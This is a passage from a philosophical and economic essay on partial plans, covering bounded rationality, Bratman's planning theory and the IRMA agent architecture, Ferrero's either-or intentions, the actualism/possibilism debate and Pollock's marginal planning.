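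The paper's advice for an overwhelming problem is to act on a best guess and think about later decisions when they come up. In the model, the guess about the first step is safe because the investment is profitable however the later choices turn out. The paper also briefly considers a project that looks unprofitable on present beliefs. The investor loses nothing by postponing it, so she should think until it looks profitable or she has nothing left to learn. A large number of possible futures is therefore a reason to start without a full plan only if starting already looks worthwhile.

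Thinking ahead is also useless if the answers go out of date before she can use them. If the best menu for office workers changed at random every month, any menu she worked out before opening would be useless by the time they arrived.

### Deciding how to decide

The investor in the model knows v, L and d, and applies the right rule without effort. A real person would have to do more thinking to work out the rule, and might first have to decide whether that was worth the time.

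Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with the question of how much to save for retirement. The first problem is choosing a sum of money. Choosing well takes thought, so the second problem is deciding how to choose, and the options include various methods of working out the sum. The third problem is deciding how to select a method, and so on without end. If a choice is rational only when the method used to make it was rationally chosen, it is unclear how anyone could ever get started.

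Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an influential reply to the regress of deciding how to decide. He shows that if the hierarchy of decisions continues beyond every finite level, it generates a model of how the agent perceives all her options, including every way of refining her perceptions. In that model she must choose the option she perceives as best, because thinking further to resolve a doubt about it is already one of the options. Lipman concludes that economists can consistently describe people of limited rationality as choosing optimally.

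This defends the economist's model better than it helps the person with a retirement account. Thorstad objects that people with limited minds do not face problems with infinitely many layers of deliberation, and that each extra layer is harder to solve and brings less benefit. Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for a satisfactory choice. Thorstad agrees that one should stop but thinks Elster gives no argument for it, because settling also involves choices, such as where to set the standard and in what order to look at the options.

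Thorstad prefers to judge each level separately. Imagine a traveler who books the first hotel that costs under $150, lies within five miles of a conference and meets a few other requirements. She passes up an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. Her method may have been the best available, given the effort it saves, but the booking is still a mistake. An investor can likewise be right to leave a question open but wrong in how she later answers it. On this view, an action can be rational even if some higher-level decision behind it was not.

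Bolton and Faure-Grimaud suggest that one way out of the regress is to act on a best guess when a problem becomes overwhelming. As it stands, this is open to Thorstad's objection to Elster, since someone still has to recognize that the problem is overwhelming. But Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's numbers offer a practical reason to stop. At a cost of 3.5, the investor would lose about 0.37, a tenth of the project's value, by spending a whole period choosing a schedule, and could gain at most 0.06, the difference between the best schedule and the worst. She cannot know this for certain without doing the calculation, but a rough rule from earlier decisions would be enough.

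### Preferring to hear the news first

Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, ask how the effort of thinking would show up in someone's preferences. In their example, a coin toss determines whether a person eats at a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or at a steakhouse, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. She can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait for the result and then choose. If working out what she feels like eating takes effort, she will prefer to wait.

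Suppose a dish she picks without thinking is worth 8 to her on average, a dish she picks after thinking is worth 10, and the effort of thinking about one menu subtracts 1.5. If she hears the result first, she thinks about only one menu and gets 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. If she has to write the list, thinking about both menus gives her 10 − 3 = 7, thinking about one gives her 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, and thinking about neither gives her 8, so she does best to fill in the list without thinking. If the effort subtracted only 0.5 per menu, she would think about both and get 9, still less than the 9.5 she would get by waiting.

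Ergin and Sarver turn this into an axiom, "aversion to contingent planning". Write αA + (1 − α)B for the task of choosing now from both menus, when the choice from A will take effect with probability α and the choice from B otherwise. The axiom holds that

if A is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as αA + (1 − α)B.

In the example, each restaurant alone is worth 8.5 and the list is worth 8. Someone who thinks without effort also satisfies the axiom, because she values the list at the average of the two menus' values, which cannot exceed the higher one. A list worth less than that average is the sign that thinking takes effort.

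A second axiom covers choices that may not take effect. Suppose her choice from the seafood menu takes effect with probability α, and otherwise she gets a fixed meal. Thinking then gains her 2α and the effort takes away 1.5, so she thinks only if α is above 0.75. The axiom requires that her ranking of the menus stay the same if the fixed meal is replaced with a different one, because the fixed meal doesn't affect how much thinking is worthwhile.

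With three standard conditions added, among them Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse, Ergin and Sarver prove that such a person values a menu A as

V(A) = max over G of ( E[ max over a in A of E(u(a) | G) ] − c(G) ),

where G is a way of thinking about her tastes and c(G) is its cost. The expression inside resembles the payoff from choosing after a signal. The difference is that the person produces the signal herself by thinking, decides how informative to make it, and pays for it. They also offer the theorem as an "as if" solution to the regress: her choices look as though she had picked the best way of thinking, whatever went on in her head.

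Both this diner and Hal would rather wait than write out a contingent plan, but for different reasons. Hal suspected there were phones he had never heard of, whereas the diner could name every dish. Raising the stakes would be one way to distinguish the two cases. If the meals mattered ten times as much, she would think about both menus, and having to write the list would add only one round of thinking. Hal's loss from committing, however, grows with the value of the phone he cannot name.

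### Interruptions, mistakes and other people

In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, the investor cannot think and act at the same time. A real investor could work on the menu during construction without delaying anything. This strengthens the case for starting with a partial plan when construction takes a long time. The case is weaker when there is no time to stop and think later. In the model, the investor loses some income while she thinks, but her customers do not leave permanently.

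In the model, thinking also either settles a question or achieves nothing, so it never leaves the decision-maker with a better guess or a confident mistake. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud leave out emotional impulses and allow only one project. They note that if she were choosing between several irreversible investments, she might sensibly stop thinking about one of them after bad news, which never happens in the simple model. Ergin and Sarver's diner can always ignore an extra dish, so she never feels regret or temptation and never overanalyzes a long menu.

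There is some evidence that people ration thought roughly as these models assume. Chabris, Laibson, Morris and colleagues asked subjects to make 27 choices between payments at different dates and timed each decision. If people spend time where it helps, they should decide faster when one option is much better than the other. A model built on that idea explained 54 percent of the variation in average decision time. But the subjects were choosing between options already in front of them, so the experiment supports the premise that thinking takes time and effort people try to save, but not the rules for when to think ahead.

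Those rules also require people to foresee what they will later do. The investor leaves the families' menu open because she correctly expects to work it out when she needs it. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) start from the finding that people very often fail to reason backwards from future choices, and study this failure in an experiment where subjects have to predict only their own actions. A person will leave too much open if she overestimates how well she will decide later, and plan too much if she underestimates it.

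When two people plan together, they have to settle who will fill the gap. *Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2009) extends the model to two partners who both need time to think. They may leave a decision out of their agreement, even though it is foreseeable and enforceable, and give one of them the right to make it later. That right tends to go to the more cautious partner, who can then sign quickly without having thought everything through. Venture capitalists leave similar gaps when they sign a preliminary "term sheet" which provides that other customary terms will apply. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also cite a study by Carsten Bienz and Uwe Walz, who found that investors generally write their exit rights into the contract only in later rounds of financing, when leaving has become a practical concern.

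Partners settle more in advance when their aims conflict more. Each worries about how the other would use the power to decide, and neither can count on the other to share what they have worked out. Their contracts are more complete than would be best for the two of them together, because they spend time settling questions they could have left until later if they had trusted each other.

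## How can someone be committed to an unfinished plan?

The restaurant investor had already paid for her restaurant before she knew the whole menu. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday may have paid for nothing yet and can still change his mind, but on Bratman's theory he is already committed, because the intention changes how he thinks and acts from then on.

Bratman's later paper *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) names three norms for anyone with a plan: consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time. In an example from his *Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman plans to fly out to see his sister. Consistency rules out buying a ticket to Paris instead. Means-end coherence requires him to work out, in time, how to get from the airport to her house. Stability requires him not to reconsider going every time he thinks of something else to do. He can violate any of these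 norms before he has filled in any details, so he can be committed to the plan while it is still unfinished.

Bratman adds that he can leave a matter open if he trusts himself to settle it in good time. In *Collective action, work, and partial plans*, Habgood-Coote (2025) turns this trust into a norm that you may leave open a question about how to do something only if you already know how to do it, and that the more you leave open, the more you need to know. As stated, the norm looks slightly too strict. A visitor who doesn't know how to reach the airport, but knows the hotel desk will tell him, can reasonably leave the question until Sunday.

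### The 1988 architecture

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman and two researchers at SRI International, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. The agent has too little time to weigh every option, so it uses its existing plans to limit what it has to weigh. The design became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. According to the overview *Bratman, Israel and Pollack*, it stores the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a library of plans.

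A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill the gaps in the agent's current plans, and an opportunity analyser monitors the surroundings and proposes options the agent was not looking for. A compatibility filter then removes any option from either source that conflicts with what the agent already intends. A deliberation process compares the remaining options and chooses one to add to the agent's plans.

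An agent that filtered out every option that conflicted with its plan would ignore a fire alarm that interfered with its schedule. The filter is therefore paired with an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option despite the conflict. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the relevant part of its plan and weighs that part against the new option. It may still decide to keep the plan.

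Suppose a hotel guest who is flying home on Sunday has two override conditions, family emergencies and offers worth more than $500. An invitation to dinner in town on Sunday night conflicts with the flight, so the guest declines without thinking about it. The guest also dismisses a Monday flight that costs $50 less. If the airline offers $600 to anyone who gives up a seat, the guest considers it, but may decide that getting home is worth more.

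The filter and the override must both take much less work than deliberation, or they would save no effort. Tests this simple make mistakes. The guest might have enjoyed the dinner more than the evening at home, and might spend an hour considering the airline's offer only to refuse it. Designers can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, and researchers have since run experiments on where to set the balance.

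When the plan has a gap, the filter rules out fewer options, but the guest is just as committed to flying home. If the guest had already decided to take the afternoon limousine, the filter would also rule out lunch with an old friend. While the transport is undecided, the guest can choose lunch, which then rules out the limousine.

### Would an unlimited thinker leave gaps?

The 1988 design treats plans as a way to cope with limited thinking time. Bratman calls people without this limit "frictionless deliberators", and *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* uses the phrase for idealized agents limited only in what they can carry out. Such people might seem to have no use for partial plans.

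Justin Snedegar argues that even planners without limited minds would leave gaps in their plans, because news could still upset very specific plans, and those plans could still clash with other people's. Suppose each detail of a plan has a 10 percent chance of being upset by news, independently of the others. A plan that fixes one detail has a 90 percent chance of surviving intact, while a plan that fixes five has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵).

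The first of these reasons counts only against plans that are specific and unconditional. A thinker who never tires could attach a condition to every detail, and then use new information to choose which part of the plan to follow without having to change it. So the argument doesn't rule out a complete contingent plan.

The second reason holds up better. Habgood-Coote's example is a dinner for two. Someone who plans fish and chips for seven has to drop the plan when they learn that their partner will be out until eight, but someone who has only planned to cook dinner can adjust. An unlimited thinker could plan to cook whenever their partner gets home, but if the partner plans to come home whenever dinner is ready, neither plan fixes a time. One of them has to commit to something simple enough for the other to rely on, and leave the rest open.

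*Deliberation, reasons, and alternatives* (Snedegar, 2018) divides partial planning into questions. Deciding to go to a concert answers one question and leaves others open. A fact can be a reason when the planner is considering one question and irrelevant when considering another. The low bus fare matters when choosing between bus and taxi, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a quartet and a recital. Habgood-Coote builds on this to measure how detailed a plan is, roughly by how many of the questions raised by the plan have already been answered.

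Someone who never gets round to the remaining questions has gone wrong, but it can be hard to say when. Leaving the airport question open on Friday is fine, and so is leaving it open on Saturday. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes a norm to fill in the details of partial plans, and that this norm governs how a person reasons over time. The article argues against Brian Hedden's book *Reasons Without Persons*, which holds that norms for what a person thinks at a single moment can explain everything a theory of rationality needs to explain. If the article is right, being committed to an unfinished plan includes a commitment to keep thinking about it.

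### Italy or Austria

In the cases so far, the planner has decided what to do but not every detail of how to do it. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, considers a harder case, in which the planner is still choosing between goals. A traveler has decided to spend part of the summer at either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, which take place at the same time. She cannot yet tell which would be better and expects to find out, but she has to start making arrangements now.

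Ferrero defines the conflict point as the moment when the traveler can no longer pursue both trips, and the determination point as the moment when she judges one of them better, if she ever does. The determination point comes no later than the conflict point. Suppose the conference publishes its program on May 15, and on June 1 she has to pay for one trip and release the other booking. June 1 is the conflict point regardless of what she thinks of the program. May 15 is the determination point if the program settles for her which trip is better.

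Her intention, which Ferrero calls "pro-tempore disjunctive" (an either-or intention for the time being), has six parts:

1. She pursues Italy at least until the determination point, or until the conflict point if she never reaches a judgement.
2. She pursues Austria for just as long.
3. After the determination point, she continues with Italy only if she judges Italy better.
4. After the determination point, she continues with Austria only if she judges Austria better.
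5. If she reaches the conflict point without a judgement, she goes to either one, as a matter of indifference.
6. She believes throughout that she cannot do both after the conflict point.

Ferrero clearly means the traveler to go on with the better trip, although the "only if" in the third and fourth parts, read strictly, would let her drop both trips on May 15. The fifth part is a default, and a traveler could replace it with another, such as staying at home if she still cannot choose.

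Bratman holds that rational people should be able to combine their intentions into one larger intention. Someone who intends to go to Italy and also intends to go to Austria would have to intend both trips at once, which is impossible. The intention Ferrero describes avoids this by having two stages. The person pursues both trips until the pursuits conflict, and after that pursues only one.

Bratman's theory also has trouble accounting for what the traveler does. It says that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and begins reasoning about means, but she reasons about means in two countries while she is still comparing the ends. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes choices and learns from how the outcomes differ from its expectations, also casts doubt on this supposed switch from ends to means, as well as on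 the claim that intentions come before planning.

### How this differs from not caring

Suppose someone offers you a tray with two cookies, and you want one but don't mind which. You can intend to take one or the other, and that intention is complete for the purpose, because your hand will go to one of them when you reach the tray. It also gives you some guidance, since carrying it out requires walking to the tray and not leaving empty-handed. Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starves between two identical piles of hay, lacked an intention to eat from one pile or the other.

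Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to keep the second one open. If somebody hands you the left cookie before you get to the tray, you can take it and forget the other. The traveler should not treat a cheap non-refundable flight to Italy that way, because she has a reason to keep Austria possible. She may learn next month that Austria is better, or that her archenemy (Ferrero's example) is going to the conference.

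She is also doing more than postponing the question, because she has to work at keeping both trips available. If she made no arrangements and returned to the question in June, she might find one trip sold out. Ferrero allows that waiting is sensible when preparing late has few drawbacks, but here it has serious ones.

She has other ways to hold the two projects together. She could settle on Italy and treat Austria as a fallback. She then wouldn't need to prepare for Austria while Italy is still feasible, but Austria might be expensive or impossible later. She could also write down conditions, such as Italy if a certain speaker accepts and Austria if not. Ferrero (2009) points out in *Conditional Intentions* that people who say "I will" rarely mean "no matter what", so most intentions already contain unstated conditions. The pro-tempore intention is simpler than either alternative because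 she doesn't need to rank the trips or know beforehand what would decide between them. It may turn into one of the others as she learns more.

### What she pays and what she has ruled out

Suppose a non-refundable ticket to either country costs $200 and a refundable one $260. If she buys two refundable tickets and later cancels one, she spends $60 more than she would have on a single non-refundable ticket. She also has to write a talk for a conference she may not attend, and until June she has money tied up in two trips. Ferrero also counts as drawbacks the delay and the loss of any other use she could have made of the time and money. Keeping both options open is worthwhile if she expects to gain more from the better choice than she loses by waiting. That expected gain is again the value of flexibility.

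The traveler has already decided a good deal. She will not go to Portugal or stay at home, and she will not take any step toward one trip that makes the other impossible. This makes her more predictable in one respect than someone who has chosen Italy. Until June 1 she will buy only a refundable ticket, while someone set on Italy might also buy a nonrefundable one.

The advantage reverses later. If a friend in Vienna wants to know in April where the traveler will be in July, "Italy or Austria" is less informative than "Italy". But it is more informative than "somewhere in Europe", which sounds like a single definite plan though it leaves far more open. Ferrero pictures the plan as an area that the traveler will stay inside. Other people can coordinate with her if they know the area's rough size and shape, and they seldom need to know her exact path.

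When the traveler drops Austria in May, she carries out the intention she formed in April, just as someone who intended to take a cab if it rained carries out that intention by taking one when it rains. Ferrero therefore distinguishes whether a person is settled from what she is settled on. The traveler is fully settled on a plan that leaves a lot open.

Ferrero goes further, claiming that every partial plan has this structure. If you intend to reach the airport and could take any of several routes, you intend for the time being to take one of them. The main difference is that the choice of route soon stops mattering, while the choice between Italy and Austria changes the whole summer. This account fits an undecided choice, where the planner has the options in view, better than it fits an unspecified step. A guest who has not thought about transport has no list of options to pursue, and he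 needs to keep only one good route available, not all of them. Bratman's looser demand, that he find some means in time, fits his case better.

### Holton's partial intentions

Richard Holton explains such cases with a different state of mind. His paper *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008) describes someone who will lose his library borrowing privileges unless he returns or renews his badly overdue books today. He could drop them off after a seminar, but he knows he is likely to cycle straight home with his head full of ideas. He could renew them online, but the password is at home and he would have to bring his laptop. He sets off for the seminar carrying both the books and the laptop.

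In *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Archer uses the story to set two requirements for an account of the man's intentions. First, he must not count as irrational for having both plans, even though returning the books means he cannot renew them. Second, it must be irrational for him to leave either the books or the laptop behind while he has both plans. Saying that he fully intends to return the books and fully intends to renew them fails the first requirement, because rational people do not intend things they know to be incompatible. Saying that he merely intends to do one or the other fails the second, because returning the books would be enough and he could rationally leave the laptop in his office.

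Holton's solution is that a person can partially intend each of several alternatives. He calls an intention partial when the person has at least one other intention aimed at the same end. He compares this with belief. Someone can be 45 percent confident of rain and 55 percent confident of no rain without contradiction, and partial intentions should likewise be allowed to conflict.

Archer replies that this defines partial intention by the situation it was supposed to explain. Under this definition, the man has two competing intentions for one end, but we still don't know what about them makes it rational to have both. The comparison with belief doesn't help, because a person can be unsure of a promotion without having a separate thought about not getting it.

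On Archer's own account, the man fully intends to try to return the books and fully intends to try to renew them. Packing the books and the laptop is part of trying, and the two attempts do not conflict. Holton had anticipated this account and objected that nothing blocks the man from reaching the library, so if he gets home with the books still in his bag, he will not even have tried to return them. Archer answers that forgetfulness is also an obstacle, and that a person can intend to try something and then forget.

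This answer works for the library books, where the second plan is a backup in case the first fails. But the traveler may drop Austria even though nothing has gone wrong with it, because Italy turned out to be better. Archer also holds that trying to do something means doing everything you can toward it at the time. By that standard, trying to reach Italy might require taking the best available flight even if it made Austria impossible, which the traveler doesn't intend to do.

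Ferrero disputes Holton's claim that partial intentions are needed to explain certain actions. In another of Holton's examples, a storm has brought down a tree. The owner could lever it away with a crowbar, cut it up with a chainsaw, drag it with a rope or call a tree company. Holton says that only a partial intention to use the company explains why the owner phones it. Ferrero replies that the pro-tempore intention explains the call just as well, when combined with the belief that getting the company requires phoning. It also explains why the owner phones at nine, because he will spend the rest of the morning preparing the other methods, and why he asks a neighbor to keep the saw available. A partial intention to use the company would not explain the request about the saw. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of the book in which Holton developed the idea,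 also finds that full intentions are enough if their contents are described correctly.

Ferrero's account also meets both of Archer's requirements. An ordinary either-or intention allowed the man to leave the laptop behind. A pro-tempore intention requires him to pursue both plans for the time being, so he has to pack for both. The books case needs one adjustment, since he will drop the renewal once he has returned the books, rather than once he judges returning them to be better.

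### Do intentions come in degrees?

Simon Goldstein's *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (2016) gives another reason to believe in partial intentions, one that does not depend on backup plans. The original paradox concerns an author who believes every sentence in her book but also believes, as she admits in the preface, that the book contains a mistake. Intentions can raise the same problem. Suppose someone intends to run twenty errands this week and has an independent 95 percent chance of completing each one. Her chance of completing all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If rationality required her to combine her intentions, she would have to intend to complete all twenty while expecting to fail.

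Goldstein concludes that there is no such requirement. Intentions instead come in degrees that obey the rules of probability, and a person intends something to the degree that she has the dispositions that go with fully intending it. The traveler might intend Italy to degree 0.5 and Austria to degree 0.5. Since the trips exclude each other, she intends "Italy or Austria" to degree 1. This fits the sense that she is wholly committed to going and only half committed to each place. It also explains why she cannot fully intend both, since the degrees would add up to 2, which is above the maximum of 1.

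But her dispositions differ in strength. She is fully disposed to prepare for Italy and fully disposed to prepare for Austria, but only half disposed to go to each. A single number for each trip cannot record both her disposition to prepare and her disposition to go. The person at the cookie tray could also have 0.5 for each cookie, with no reason to keep both within reach. Goldstein's degrees usefully describe how firmly someone is attached to each branch, but they leave out what she has to do about the branches before she chooses one.

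Ferrero's account explains the traveler's commitment best because it specifies what she must do before the conflict point, what may change her course, and what counts as giving up. Goldstein's errands example is still a problem for Ferrero, who relies on the requirement that intentions combine. But the errands conflict only because something will probably go wrong, whereas the traveler knows from the start that she cannot make both trips. She needs a plan for that conflict even if people with long lists of errands do not need one for theirs.

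### Too many open branches

Ferrero warns that the same simplicity makes this kind of intention a tool for "massive procrastination". Someone who dislikes choosing can take on one incompatible project after another, always for the time being, and put off choosing between them until it requires much greater sacrifices.

An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each branch will turn out to be worth anything between 0 and 10, all values equally likely, and the planner will learn the values before she chooses. With n independent branches, the best one is worth 10n / (n + 1) on average. If keeping a branch alive costs 0.6, the results are:

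| Branches kept alive | Average value of the best | Cost of keeping them | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Three branches are best here, and a planner with eight does worse than if she had picked one at random at the start. Each new branch helps less than the one before but takes just as much effort. A procrastinator may not notice, because each one still makes the eventual choice a little better.

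Ferrero's remedy is to choose projects whose preparations overlap and to rely on means that serve several purposes. If the traveler can give the same talk at the conference and the festival, or buy a rail pass that covers both countries, the second branch takes less work or money to keep. In the example, halving the cost per branch to 0.3 would make five branches worth keeping.

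## How do you value a plan before its gaps are filled?

A partial plan has no single expected value until the planner makes an assumption about how its gaps will be filled. The planner with three open branches could expect 7.5 only because the example let her learn what each branch was worth and then take the best. The formula for the value of flexibility rests on the same assumption. In practice, the planner may fill a gap badly, or someone else may fill it.

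Suppose an open plan is worth 10 with a good completion and −5 with a bad one, and the alternative is a settled plan worth 4.

| Assumption about the open plan | Its value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best completion | 10 | Open plan |
| The worst completion | −5 | Settled plan |
| An 80% chance of the good completion | 7 | Open plan |
| A 50% chance of the good completion | 2.5 | Settled plan |

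If p is the chance of a good completion, the open plan is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5. That is more than 4 only when p is above 0.6.

A planner can reasonably assume the best completion if she will fill the gaps herself, will know by then which completion is best, and will carry it out. She can reasonably assume the worst if an opponent will fill them, for instance when a contract lets a hostile partner choose the delivery date. Otherwise she has to estimate p, and she can't do that by counting completions, because a plan with nine good completions and one bad one is still a poor bet if she always ends up with the bad one.

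She may also be able to change p. At 0.5 she should take the settled plan and get 4. If an afternoon's preparation would raise p to 0.8, the open plan would be worth 7, so the preparation is worth up to 3 to her. A planner who always assumes the best completion would see no point in preparing, because she would value the open plan at 10 either way.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long argued over whether a person should go by the best thing she could do later or by what she would actually do. The standard example comes from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and he is able to write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining and letting someone else do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia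 of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the example goes back to Holly Smith, whose 1978 version is about a graduate student who needs comments on a paper.

Accepting the review is a partial plan, and writing it is the gap. With the payoffs above, accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −5, and declining is worth 4. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him over his whole life. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted. Both agree that he could write the review but wouldn't, and they disagree about whether the fact that he wouldn't affects what he ought to do.

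Critics object that possibilism implies the professor should accept the review however terrible the consequences of not writing it would be. Michael Zimmerman and other possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and also a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write it. Critics add that a friend who knew him well would tell him to decline. Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what you tell him, and lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left.

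Christopher Woodard gives a non-moral example of the problem. Smith would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying, and would not board the plane after buying the ticket. Zimmerman accepts that Smith should buy the ticket anyway, since boarding is under Smith's control, but this is hard to believe, and hard to follow as advice about spending money.

Actualism also has the problem that the professor seems to escape a duty simply because he is lazy. Worse, if a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he should kill today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

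Possibilism can also be too lenient. In an example from Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow. But he will give only if he spends this evening reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilism permits the video games because he could still give tomorrow. Reading Singer plays the same role as the afternoon's preparation, and possibilism gives Andy no reason to do it.

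Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they hold both that the professor ought to decline and that he ought to accept and then write. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces, they explain why this is not a contradiction. The reason to decline is that he would not write the review if he accepted, and that reason would disappear if he did accept and write it. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) points out that Jackson and Pargetter also separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. Whether to accept and which whole course of action to take are questions about different sets of options, so they can have different answers.

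This forces them to deny that if someone ought to do two things together, he ought to do each of them. Their method also gives different answers depending on how one groups the options. Suppose a man could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, ranked from best to worst, and would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If the choice is between gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble, although going to work would be better. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that he ought to go to work when all three options are considered. A planner should therefore be wary of comparing one definite plan with "anything else", because the second option is only as good as what she would actually do instead.

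Some philosophers, called "securitists", take a position in between, treating what the professor would do later as fixed only if he cannot control it now. If forming a firm intention today would get the review written, accepting and writing it is an option for him. If no intention he could form today would get it written, he should decline. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, propose two moral "oughts" to keep the advantages of both sides.

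The debate usually assumes that there is already a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* (2023) develops an alternative that allows for an open future, in which there may be no such fact yet. If there is only a probability that he would write the review, the threshold of 0.6 applies again.

When choosing between plans, the professor should start with the actualist's forecast, since an outcome worth 10 shouldn't count if he will never bring it about. But the securitists are right that he shouldn't forecast his own conduct as if he had no control over it. Before he declines, he should ask whether anything he could do today, such as promising the editor a draft by a certain date, would get him to write the review.

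### Plans that cover different amounts of ground

The professor was choosing between two ways of answering one invitation, but many plans differ in how much they cover. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that expected value cannot rank such plans.

In his example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is worth 5, delivering it to office 2 is worth 4, and recharging the battery is worth 3. The plan "deliver to office 1" then has a competitor with a higher value, because "deliver to office 2, then recharge" is worth 7. "Deliver to office 1, then recharge" is worth 8, but some longer plan will be worth even more. If it is rational to adopt a plan only when no competitor has a higher expected value, the robot can hardly ever adopt one.

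A ban on plans that tack on an unrelated errand would rule out some good plans too. In Pollock's example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once might damage the springs, so two trips are better. But the two-trip plan joins two plans with separate goals, so the ban would exclude it.

A plan that covered the agent's whole future would leave nothing to add, so one could at least compare such plans. This proposal is Savage's "look before you leap" again, and Pollock rejects it for the reason Savage gave, that nobody could work out such a plan.

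Pollock also shows that people need very little of such a plan. In his example, a table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2, and you get $100 if a robot arm removes the block. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one, and each block has an even chance of being greasy. You have 300 turns, and between turns you can pay $1 to look at the table. The first push of any button earns 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average, while pushing again for a block that wasn't removed earns only $8. So you should push each button once and never look, which earns $15,900 on average. Everyone Pollock asked found this plan quickly, but none of the decision-theoretic planning programs he had surveyed could. A policy covering every state of knowledge the player could reach would need more than 10⁷⁴³ entries. People can ignore nearly all of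 those states because their plan will never reach them.

Pollock's alternative is to judge a plan by what it adds to everything else the agent intends to do. He merges all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out into a "master plan", M. The marginal expected value of a new plan P is then

MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M).

For example, recharging the battery adds little if the master plan already includes replacing it this afternoon. The agent can also drop or swap plans, and it should make any change that raises the master plan's expected value. Suppose the robot first adopts "office 2, then recharge", worth 7. When it later considers swapping office 2 for office 1, it makes the swap because doing so adds 1. Recharging is in the master plan both before and after the swap, so it no longer distorts the comparison.

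Pollock calls this "locally global planning". It never finishes, because the agent can always look for another improvement. A satisficer in Simon's sense settles for a good enough plan, whereas Pollock's agent replaces such a plan when it finds a better one. To avoid rethinking everything each time, the agent presumes that a new plan's value adds to that of the old ones unless it finds that they interact. Pollock leaves open whether an agent can detect such interactions efficiently.

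Pollock's proposal deals with differences in scope, but the master plan has gaps too. If it consists of thirty ten-step plans, it gives the agent 300 instructions and no guidance on anything else, so EV(M) still depends on how the agent will act in situations the plans leave out. Filling these gaps early can lower the plan's value, although Pollock suggests that an agent can probably improve a master plan by deciding whatever it leaves open. The planner who could expect 7.6 by waiting for a forecast, and 6 by settling on option B today, would lose 1.6 in expected value by adding "choose B" to her plan. Pollock's formula gives the same result, provided that EV(M) accounts for what she will learn.

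The rule is also risky if the agent acts before it has finished improving the plan. An open plan worth 15p − 5 has positive value when p is above one third. At p = 0.5, an agent that has thought of nothing better will adopt it and expect 2.5. If the agent later thinks of the settled plan worth 4, switching adds 1.5, but only if it can still switch. The professor, for example, may not think of declining until after he has accepted.

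### Proving that a rough plan can work

Designers of planning software often want to know whether a rough plan has any workable completion, and how good the best one could be. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, Jason Wolfe's thesis at Berkeley, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key. That is too many to plan one by one, so a planner has to use "high-level actions", such as delivering a conference talk, and ideally check whether a sequence of them works before filling in the details.

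Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Wolfe describe a high-level action by the set of situations an agent could reach through the different ways of carrying it out. They call this description "angelic" because the agent will settle the open details in its own interest. The exact set is often hard to work out, so the planner uses two approximations. The inner set contains only situations the agent can certainly reach, and the outer set contains every situation it might be able to reach.

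If the plan's inner set contains a situation that meets the goal, some completion must succeed, and the agent can commit to the rough plan at once. If the outer set contains no such situation, the agent can discard the plan along with all its completions. Otherwise it fills in some detail and checks again.

The same idea works for costs. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, treat an abstract plan as a set of concrete plans and put a lower and an upper bound on the cost of the best one. Suppose a traveler will leave for the airport from either a hotel, where a bus costs $5 and a cab $30, or a friend's house, where the only choice is a $45 cab. "Get to the airport" then has a lower bound of $5 and an upper bound of $45.

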